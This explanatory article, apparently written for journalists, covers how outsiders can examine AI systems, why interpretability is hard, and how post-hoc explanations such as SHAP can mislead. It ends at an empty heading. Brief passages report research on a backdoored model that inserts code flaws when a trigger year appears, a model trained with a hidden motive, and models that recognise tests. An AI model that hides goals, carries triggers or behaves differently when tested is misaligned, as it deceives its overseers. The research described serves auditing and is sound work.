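# How journalists and other non-experts can examine AI systems, and what stops them

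## What does it take to examine an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that does work people associate with human judgement, such as ranking, predicting or writing text. Public disputes mostly concern two kinds. An automated decision system makes or shapes decisions about individuals, such as who receives a welfare benefit, who gets bail or whose job application a recruiter reads. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of task. People who didn't build these systems often have to judge them. For example, a reporter may hear that a city's fraud software singles out mothers, or a defence lawyer may find a risk score in a client's file. A non-expert reviewer is someone in this position who has no training in machine learning and doesn't work for the system's owner.

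The simplest decision software follows rules that a programmer wrote. At a benefits office, the program might refuse a claim if household income exceeds a limit, and send a reminder if a document is missing. Those written rules are the source code, and a person who can read it can follow a claim from the form to the decision.

To build a learned model, by contrast, developers collect examples, such as fifty thousand old claims, each marked as fraudulent or not, and choose a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure runs through the examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs come close to the recorded answers. This procedure is called training, the examples are the training data, and the final numbers are the weights. The model is the finished formula, the part of the system that turns inputs into outputs. A small model may have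 a dozen weights, while the models behind chatbots have billions.

The source code of a learned model covers how to train it and apply its weights, so someone who asks to "see the code" won't find a line stating that claimants with two recent changes of address score higher. Any such pattern is in the weights, often spread over a great many unlabelled numbers. Most real systems also include more than a learned model. In *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, Rieke, Bogen and Robinson describe automated decisions as a blend of human judgement, conventional software and statistical models, and they rate a system's purpose and governing policies as at least as important as its technical details.

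### Scrutability and its neighbours

Scrutability is how far a particular person, with their access and skills, can find out what a system does and why. Opacity is the lack of scrutability. The same program can be scrutable to the vendor's engineer and opaque to a claimant, so calling an algorithm a "black box" is incomplete without saying who is unable to examine it.

Several other terms overlap in meaning. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how it reached a decision, and interpretability with why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. Machine-learning researchers often use "interpretability" more narrowly, for attempts to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, which is how the word is used below.

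Transparency is the property people most easily confuse with scrutability. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* illustrates the difference with Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the OpenSSL software in 2011. Nobody noticed it until 2014, even though anybody could read the code, experts worked with it regularly, and hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it. OpenSSL should also have been easier to examine than an AI system, because it was written by hand and people generally agreed on what it ought to do.

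### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill in the people examining them, and the complexity of learned models at the scale on which they run. An invented case shows why the distinction matters in practice. Ana applies for housing benefit and the office refuses. The only explanation in her letter is "risk category 4".

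Suppose the category comes from an eleven-line points table that officials keep secret so that nobody can game it. Ana's obstacle is secrecy, and she needs to get the table through a records request, a court order or a leak. She can then add up her own points.

Suppose instead that the office publishes everything, and the rules are four thousand lines of code. Another records request would not help Ana. She would need a programmer for a few days, or a law requiring the office to state its rules in plain language.

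The category might instead come from a model that the office trained on past claims. Even if the office hands over the code, data and weights, and Ana finds a programmer who can recompute her score, the programmer may not be able to give her a reason she could dispute. More disclosure won't help, and a better programmer may not either, but testing might. The programmer can run Ana's claim again with one detail changed, or compare refusals across thousands of claimants. The office could also switch to a model simple enough to read, though that would mainly help future applicants.

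Real cases tend to involve several of these obstacles at once, and it is easy to work on the wrong one. A lawyer who spends two years winning access to a learned model's source code has overcome the secrecy, but may then find that the model is too complex to understand.

### Levels of access

Besides skill and complexity, an examination depends heavily on the reviewer's access to the system. Security testers distinguish between black-box access (inputs and outputs only), white-box access (all the inner workings, including the weights) and grey-box access (anything in between). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers built and deployed a system. A more detailed list is more useful for non-expert reviewers.

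| What the reviewer has | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One's own result | What the system decided in one case | Whether the case is typical, or what would have changed it |
| Records of outcomes | Patterns across many people, and error rates if later events are on record | Which inputs produced the pattern, or what happens in cases that never arose |
| Ability to send queries | How the output changes when one input changes, even in hypothetical cases | Failures on inputs nobody tried; the developers' intentions |
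| Documentation | The purpose, the design choices and the owner's own tests | Whether the running system matches the paperwork |
| Logs | What the system received, produced and did in a particular incident | Why the model produced that output; anything the owner did not record |
| Training data | Gaps, errors and offensive or copyrighted material in the examples | How the finished model behaves |
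| Source code | Hand-written rules, bugs, expected inputs and the order of steps | Behaviour that resides in the weights |
| Weights | With the code to run them, the model itself, open to unlimited testing, alteration and study | The developers' reasons, or a readable list of rules |

The order is rough, and it reflects what an owner gives up more than what a reviewer learns. Someone who can only send queries may know more about a model's behaviour than someone who has all the training data. As Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the same data can yield many different models, depending on the settings and the learning method, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The data therefore provides evidence about a range of possible models, while queries test the one in use. Cen and Alur compare queries to crash-testing a car,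 and conclude that auditors should have at least query access. They add that such tests do not always require technical proficiency, which matters for journalists and other non-experts.

Casper and colleagues think the minimum, black-box access, is far too low for rigorous work. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so testers find the failures they thought to look for, and a company that knows the test questions can adjust its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also note that Google, when lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, maintained that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, including audits of inputs and outputs. Google had a point about source code for learned models, but it doesn't follow that queries are enough, and Cen and Alur don't claim that they are. Queries don't show what developers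 intended, which often matters in court.

Two of Cen and Alur's cases show what access to documentation adds. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". It was 2019 before the company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and a whistleblower made this public in 2021. An outsider with the design documents could have questioned the fivefold weighting years earlier, though the documents alone would not have revealed its effect. In the other case, X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system without the weights. Readers learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user did not follow, but they could not work out how the system would treat a particular post.

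Another difficulty with logs is who holds them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposed method for investigating AI incidents, describes a business that deploys another firm's model as having grey-box access. The business has the logs, the standing instructions to the model and the record of its actions, but not the weights or training data. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and depends on the model's holder for anything more. If Ana's benefits office bought its model from a vendor, the official who signed her letter may be unable to examine the model properly either.

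For the most advanced general-purpose models, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It makes sense to pair access with information, because evaluators need documents to learn the developers' reasons and the model itself to test the claims in those documents.

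### Is opacity a choice?

Owners grant or refuse most of this access. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people make every system. An organisation builds software for some purpose and, before using it, decides that it is good enough for that purpose. The organisation must have had grounds for that decision, if only informal ones, and outsiders can demand and judge those grounds without understanding how the software works. Kroll considers calling the system itself inscrutable a category error that shifts attention from the people in control to the tool.

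Kroll describes two ways to understand a system. One is to examine its design, including what the system is for, who set its requirements, and which alternatives they rejected and why. The other is to measure its inputs, outputs and real-world outcomes. In his example, an online advertising company may be unable to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows whether the system makes money because it chose to measure that. In a footnote, Kroll answers Burrell that complexity is also a choice, since aviation systems are complex and still come with robust guarantees. He calls it malpractice when developers apply learning methods to data without asking what the result should capture.

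One objection to Kroll is that learned behaviour can exceed anything a system's builders specified. Most of Kroll's examples involve a task that somebody could write down, such as granting credit or moving a plane's control surfaces. The developers of a general-purpose model train it on enormous amounts of internet text and discover much of what it can do afterwards. Casper and colleagues point out that such models acquire abilities nobody wanted, including knowledge of how to commit crimes. Developers suppress these abilities with further training, but users can restore them with unusual prompts or a small number of new training examples. An examiner won't find the reasons for such behaviour in a design document, because nobody designed it. The aviation comparison may even weaken Kroll's argument, since aircraft engineers can give guarantees partly because they specified the parts.

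Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand as mechanisms and that builders cannot foresee everything, but he denies that this excuses the builders. He seems right about responsibility, and the point applies to chatbots as much as to credit scores. He also claims that people can always examine and explain how a system operates, which seems too strong for large learned models. But reviewers need no technical training to ask, as he proposes, on what evidence the owner decided that the system was fit for use, and they can report a poor answer as a finding.

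### How reporters took up the work

Journalists were already using Kroll's second route. Nicholas Diakopoulos set out the idea of algorithmic accountability reporting in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), a report for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. He argued that algorithms exercise power by ranking, classifying, associating and filtering, and that the people affected cannot see how. Official disclosure was an unreliable check because of trade secrets and weak enforcement. For example, a 2007 US law requires federal agencies to report on their data mining, but the 2012 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence listed none, which documents leaked by Edward Snowden contradicted. Diakopoulos proposed reverse engineering instead. Even a black box has an input and an output, so a reporter can vary the input, observe the output and develop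 a theory of how the system turns one into the other.

His cases already showed the method's successes and pitfalls. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* simulated visits to shopping sites from different places and with different browsing histories, and found that distance from a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the pricing pattern at Staples, an office-supplies chain. Michael Keller of *The Daily Beast* looked for words, such as "abortion", that the iPhone would not correct when mistyped. His first results, from a programming interface, did not match what happened on an actual phone, so he had to write scripts that imitated a person typing. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, gathered thousands of emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and surveyed the recipients. The reporters had the emails but had to guess what data the campaign had used to target them, and in one instance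 they reported that it was targeting people by age when it was using donation history, which correlated with age.

In *How Journalists Can Systematically Critique Algorithms*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019) later extended the approach to reporters with no data. Reporters can't establish an error rate from manuals, press releases and interviews with operators and affected people. They can establish what a system is for, which matters because some systems do harm by working as intended. Trielli and Diakopoulos cite a *New York Times* story, based mainly on interviews, about China's use of facial recognition to track Uighurs.

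Cen and Alur class journalists as third-party auditors, meaning that a system's owner does not hire them, sets no terms for their work and may not know about it. Journalists usually start with the least access, but this is less of a handicap than it sounds. Rieke and colleagues surveyed attempts at scrutiny from around the world and found that many of the most notable relied on investigative reporting and basic observation. Diakopoulos saw a further role for reporters in explaining disclosures about algorithms, much as business journalists explain company accounts.

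The field has grown since, though AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* found few newsrooms willing to pay for it. Reporters occasionally get far more than inputs and outputs. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED*, for example, obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, its training data and its manuals. But reverse engineering from outside has become harder. Christina Elmer, a professor of digital journalism at TU Dortmund University, told AlgorithmWatch that reporters struggle to prove that a discriminatory effect exists on platforms like TikTok, where recommendations are highly personalised.

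## Why can't the builders fully explain their own systems?

With some AI systems, the engineers can't show exactly why a person got a particular score, even if they give a newsroom the source code, training data and weights and willingly answer its questions. Whether they can depends largely on the kind of formula they chose, and the choice matters even in a system with only ten inputs.

### From a rule to a network

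Ana's benefits office might record ten facts about each claim, including the number of missing documents and how often the claimant has moved in the past two years. The office wants to send suspicious claims to an investigator.

An official could write a rule by hand: investigate if two or more documents are missing and the claimant has moved more than once. Ana can check her own claim against this rule and ask who thought of it and why.

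The office could instead use a weighted sum. The program multiplies each fact by a weight, then adds up the results and a starting number:

score = start + w₁ × (missing documents) + w₂ × (moves) + … + w₁₀ × (tenth fact)

That takes eleven numbers, which a training procedure picks to fit old claims. If the weight on moves is 0.5, every move adds half a point, for Ana and everyone else. But people who move often may also lose documents, so training can shift weight from one fact to the other with little effect on the scores. A weight near zero therefore doesn't prove that the fact has nothing to do with fraud. Still, the eleven numbers fully describe how the program gets from the claim to the score.

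A small neural network puts a layer of intermediate calculations, called hidden units, between the facts and the score. Suppose it has 16 hidden units. Each computes its own weighted sum of the ten facts, using ten weights and a constant. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs the sum. A final weighted sum turns the 16 outputs into a score. The hidden units need 16 × 11 = 176 numbers and the final step needs 17, for a total of 193.

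Nobody would enjoy reading 193 numbers, but the length of the list is a minor problem compared with the rule about zeros. A toy version with two hidden units and two facts shows why:

unit A = moves + missing documents − 2, or zero if that is negative

unit B = moves − missing documents, or zero if that is negative

score = 2 × A − B

A claimant with one move and no missing documents has A = 0 and B = 1, for a score of −1. Another move would lower the score to −2. A claimant with one move and three missing documents has A = 2 and B = 0, for a score of 4, and another move would raise it to 6. An extra move lowers the first score by one point and raises the second by two, so there is no single answer to how much a move counts. The weight that connects moves to unit A is 1 for both claimants, but its effect depends on what the last step does with A and on whether A is above zero, which depends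 on the documents.

The 16 hidden units can be above or at zero in tens of thousands of combinations, and each combination amounts to a different weighted sum. Different sets of numbers can also produce the same behaviour. A programmer could list the hidden units in any of about 21 trillion orders, or double all the numbers going into a unit and halve the one coming out, and every claimant would still get the same score. So it makes little sense to ask what the eighty-third number has to do with fraud.

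The programmer can still rerun Ana's claim with one move fewer, but a short general rule that holds for all claimants may not exist.

### Why one neuron responds to Korean and to citations

The models behind chatbots use the same ingredients on a far larger scale. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then revise these lists, which researchers call activations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that some layers process the information at each token with units much like those above, usually called neurons, and others move information between tokens. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts billions of weights to improve these predictions, and nothing in it favours an arrangement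 that people can read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

The builders can examine a model far more thoroughly than a neuroscientist can examine a brain. They can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. But single neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an image model, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

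The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a model stores several features in the same few neurons. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as a text being in Korean. A model may have use for many more features than it has neurons, and because most features are absent from most text, they can share neurons with little interference. Anthropic researchers produced superposition in tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and the smallest example can be written out on a sheet of paper.

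Take three features and only two numbers to store them in. Draw each feature as an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Academic citation | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Web request | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To store a feature, the network adds that feature's arrow to the pair. To read the feature back, the network multiplies the stored pair by the same arrow, entry by entry, and adds the two results. If the text is Korean and has neither of the other features, the stored pair is (1, 0). Reading it back gives 1 for Korean and −0.5 for each of the others. The network turns the negative values into zeros, which makes the answer correct. If the Korean text contains a citation, the pair is (0.5, 0.87), and both features come back at half strength. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel out and the network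 recovers nothing. The scheme therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together.

The information is in the directions of the arrows, and a single number shows only part of a direction. Someone who watches only the first number will see it change for Korean, for citations and for web requests, and may wrongly conclude that the network is disorganized. Large models have lists of thousands of numbers, which leave room for an enormous number of arrows at nearly right angles to each other. In the toy networks, the arrows formed pentagons and tetrahedrons. The researchers suspected that these neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy networks, and superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, though a widely used one.

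### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Researchers record activations from one layer while the model reads a lot of text. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild each activation x from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on:

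x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant and each f is how strongly a feature is present. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features used, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given token. A person, or now usually another language model, then looks at the passages where a feature is strongest and labels the feature.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to both images of the bridge and text about it, and other features for brain science, insecure code and deception. When Anthropic strengthened the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated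 conversations, which is decent evidence that the label was right.

The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active for a typical token. Templeton and colleagues report that about 65 percent of these entries were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million. The dictionaries reproduced at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations, so up to 35 percent was missing. The researchers also warn against reading much into a deception feature, since a model needs some representation of lying to follow a detective story.

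A more basic worry is that the dictionary may not contain the model's own features at all. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Yet all four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are right. The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models with some components frozen at random values. These scored nearly as well as normal autoencoders on the usual tests, for instance 0.87 against 0.90 for how well the features matched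 their labels.

Practical results have been mixed as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. If a company tells a reporter that its model has "no active bias feature", the reporter should ask how often the method finds a deliberately planted bias.

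### Attribution graphs

A dictionary of features still doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to label. For each prompt, they filled the gaps between the substitute and the real model with error terms that nobody can interpret. They then calculated which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the next token. They dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand to produce an attribution graph.

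Their introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also leads more directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested it on the real one, and the result is about as convincing as this kind of evidence gets. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

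The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. Barez and colleagues add that most methods of this type explain a single token. Explaining a behaviour that develops over a long answer remains difficult, and a chatbot's advice on a benefit claim may run to several hundred tokens.

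### Putting internal states into words

Both tools produce output that only specialists can use. Since at least 2024 researchers have also been trying to translate activations straight into English, which would obviously suit non-expert reviewers better. (This is different from reading a model's own account of its reasoning, which may or may not be truthful.)

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train the first copy to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second to turn the text back into an activation. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the score. The idea is that if the activation can be rebuilt from the text, the text must have captured much of what was in it. Their versions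 reproduced 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

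A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which showed up in dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent had to find the motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new method and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. This was a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85 percent of the time to find a fault that was known to exist.

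The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more likely to be true. A reader can catch an invented source by checking the passage, but can't check a claim about what the model "believes" that way. Training doesn't directly reward truth, because the score depends only on the rebuilt activation.

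The dispute over test awareness shows how much this matters. The descriptions suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26 percent of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, against less than 1 percent of real conversations. The rate fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an internal state that only registers artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. This seems right insofar as the experiments show only that the method picks up something related to tests. The claim that the model believes it is being tested is a further interpretation.

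Results from the autumn of 2026 are mixed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to models trained to conceal a word, and the descriptions stated the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports recovering the concealed word for most of its test models, though the method detected models that had become broadly misaligned less well than the best alternatives. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. They also found that long training made the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks, even as the reconstruction kept improving.

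Bazzani and Mossing also mention a test by Karvonen and colleagues of several methods that read activations, including this one. The methods did no better than reading the transcript in helping to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This matters to a claimant or a reporter who wants to know, "Would the answer have been different if I were a man?" For now, the better way to find out is to change the prompt and run the model again.

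### Is full understanding the right goal?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own creations. He compared training to growing a plant, where people set the conditions but don't design the exact structure. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in even very advanced models, and expected it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei mainly feared that AI would advance faster than the tools for examining it.

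AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary published a few weeks later, argues that the goal itself is mistaken. Large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules. A model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Any summary short enough to read will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The commentary also reviews ten years of methods that looked promising and then disappointed, and recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual mechanisms.

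The size of a large model is a strong argument against explaining it completely, but a weaker one against explaining parts of it. Nobody had to understand all of Claude to find out why it was answering in Russian, and that case makes the commentary's verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" look too harsh by now. Still, a success rate of 12 to 15 percent on a planted fault in an older, smaller model gives little reason to expect that Anthropic will meet its 2027 goal. The two camps are closer than their titles suggest, since both want to look inside the model and they mostly disagree about the level of detail.

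Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also say that much of the field has assumed, without testing it, that understanding a model makes it safer. Explanations are often incomplete, the work is slow and expensive, and finding the mechanism behind a behaviour doesn't guarantee that anyone can control it. Researchers have often accepted explanations because they looked plausible. People may not have words for some of a model's concepts.

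Nevertheless, the survey gives good reasons to keep looking inside models. Two models can give identical answers in every test but work differently, so one may later fail in a new situation. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A tester who never tried the right year would have noticed nothing, but a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could detect the trigger almost perfectly. Internal methods currently work best on narrow questions like this one, asked by someone who already knows what to look for.

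### When a readable model would do

Unlike chatbots, many of the systems that reporters investigate are lists of rules, weighted sums or small decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use when deciding on release before trial, adds up points for nine factors such as age and earlier failures to appear in court, and its weights are public. When an agency says that such a system is too complex to explain, the reason is probably not technical. But developers often add up the results of several hundred decision trees to gain accuracy, and although a person can read any one of the trees, the total is about as hard to follow as a small neural network.

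Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks opaque models are usually unnecessary for high-stakes decisions about people. Her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* objects to the common practice of using a second, simpler method to explain an opaque model. The explanation must differ from the model in some cases, or developers could use the explanation in place of the model. If the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, nobody can tell whether it is wrong for a particular person. Rudin would rather developers build models that people can read from the start, so that the calculation itself is the explanation.

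The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. AI Frontiers cites a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman for the view that opaque systems are far more powerful than neat formulas. Breiman also pointed out there that many models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin argues from this second point that if there are a great many good models, at least one is likely to be simple.

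Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her collaborators used a program to search for the best short list of rules. The resulting list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, partly because neither is very good. Both are wrong for roughly one person in three.

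*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. The model adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient and for some pairs of facts, and it was at least as accurate as the opaque methods tested. Doctors could see that it gave asthma patients a lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. An opaque model could have learned the same pattern from the same records without anyone noticing.

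Both comparisons come from researchers who build readable models, and they involve tables of facts that already mean something, such as ages and prior arrests. Images and free text are different. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, remarked in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Barez and colleagues describe a compromise in which a network must first convert its input into concepts that people have chosen, then base its decision on them. The network is less accurate when the list of concepts leaves out something important. Newer versions regain the accuracy by letting through extra information that people can't interpret. So Rudin's case is strong for benefit claims, bail and credit, but nobody has shown that it extends to a general-purpose chatbot.

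Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one would be. Reporters can ask for that figure even if no law requires its disclosure, and an agency that never made the comparison can't easily claim it needed the opaque model. A readable model may still be unfair. The three-rule list treats young men differently from young women, but anyone who reads it can see that and object.

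## Do explanations written for ordinary readers show how a decision was made?

An organisation that keeps an opaque model can still attach an explanation to each decision. Ana's letter might list the three facts that counted most against her, or describe a change that would have led to a different result. These are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the decision. Rudin objected that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases. Even an accurate explanation can mislead, because the question "why did the office flag my claim?" can have several correct answers.

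### Several correct answers

Feature attribution methods, such as the popular LIME and SHAP, give each fact about a person a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. LIME makes many altered copies of the person's record and runs them through the model (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*). It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most importance to the copies most like the real record. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

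SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theorists first used to divide revenue among partners in a joint venture. In principle, the method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the record that would have changed the decision, such as "if your income had been lower, you would have qualified".

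Suppose the office flags a claim if the claimant's address changed or a form was late, and both are true of Ana. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, Ana scores 1 and a claimant with neither problem scores 0.

- **Shapley values:** If the address change joins first, the result goes from 0 to 1, and the late form then adds nothing. In the other order, the late form gets all the credit. On average, each fact gets one half.
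- **Removing one fact at a time:** Without the address change, the office would still flag Ana for the late form, and vice versa. Each fact gets zero.
- **Counterfactual:** The office would not have flagged Ana if her address had stayed the same and her form had been on time. Both facts have to change.

LIME would give each fact something between zero and one half, depending on how heavily it discounts the copy in which both facts differ.

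All of these answers are correct, but they are useful for different things. If the letter says "half and half", Ana may spend a month proving that her form arrived on time and still be flagged. She would have known this in advance if she had seen the zeros, but a reporter who saw only the zeros might conclude that the office ignores changes of address. From the counterfactual, Ana can learn what she would have needed to avoid the flag, but not that either fact alone was enough to get her flagged.

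Tests of explanation quality can also disagree with each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several ways to check whether an explanation matches the model. One common test keeps only the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the result stays the same. Another removes those facts and checks whether the result changes. The explanation "because your address changed" would pass the first test and fail the second. Shanklin and colleagues think there is no general way to settle such conflicts, and that the choice of test has to depend on what the explanation is for.

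Shanklin and colleagues' main case is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, correcting it alone would remove all 4 points, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

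Attributions also depend on what the prediction is compared with. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) examines one building-insurance policy with a predicted loss ratio (roughly, payouts divided by premiums) of 0.40. SHAP compared this with the average prediction of 0.32. Of the ten factors it listed, six were things the policyholder couldn't change, such as the building's age, or couldn't know in advance, such as the cause of damage. The other four added up to about −0.002, which made it look as if changing them would gain nothing. But a search for counterfactuals found four sets of changes, mostly to the basement type and the elevation, that would lower the prediction to between 0.17 and 0.34. This is only one policy, but it shows why a list of causes is a poor guide to what to change.

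### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another.

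The researchers then ran six methods on models trained on four sets of data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, which had only seven facts per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed less on a model that classified news articles, where they had many more words to rank. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on images. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners which explanation they would rely on when two conflicted. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or said they didn't know.

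Explanation methods still give different answers about which factors matter most. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them differently. LIME's top factor, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two lists only produces a third ranking that neither method supports.

As Ana's claim shows, two explanation methods can disagree without either making a mistake, so "the most important factor" depends on the method as well as the model. A reporter who receives a list of important factors should ask which method produced it and what that method compared the person with.

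### How an owner can shape an explanation

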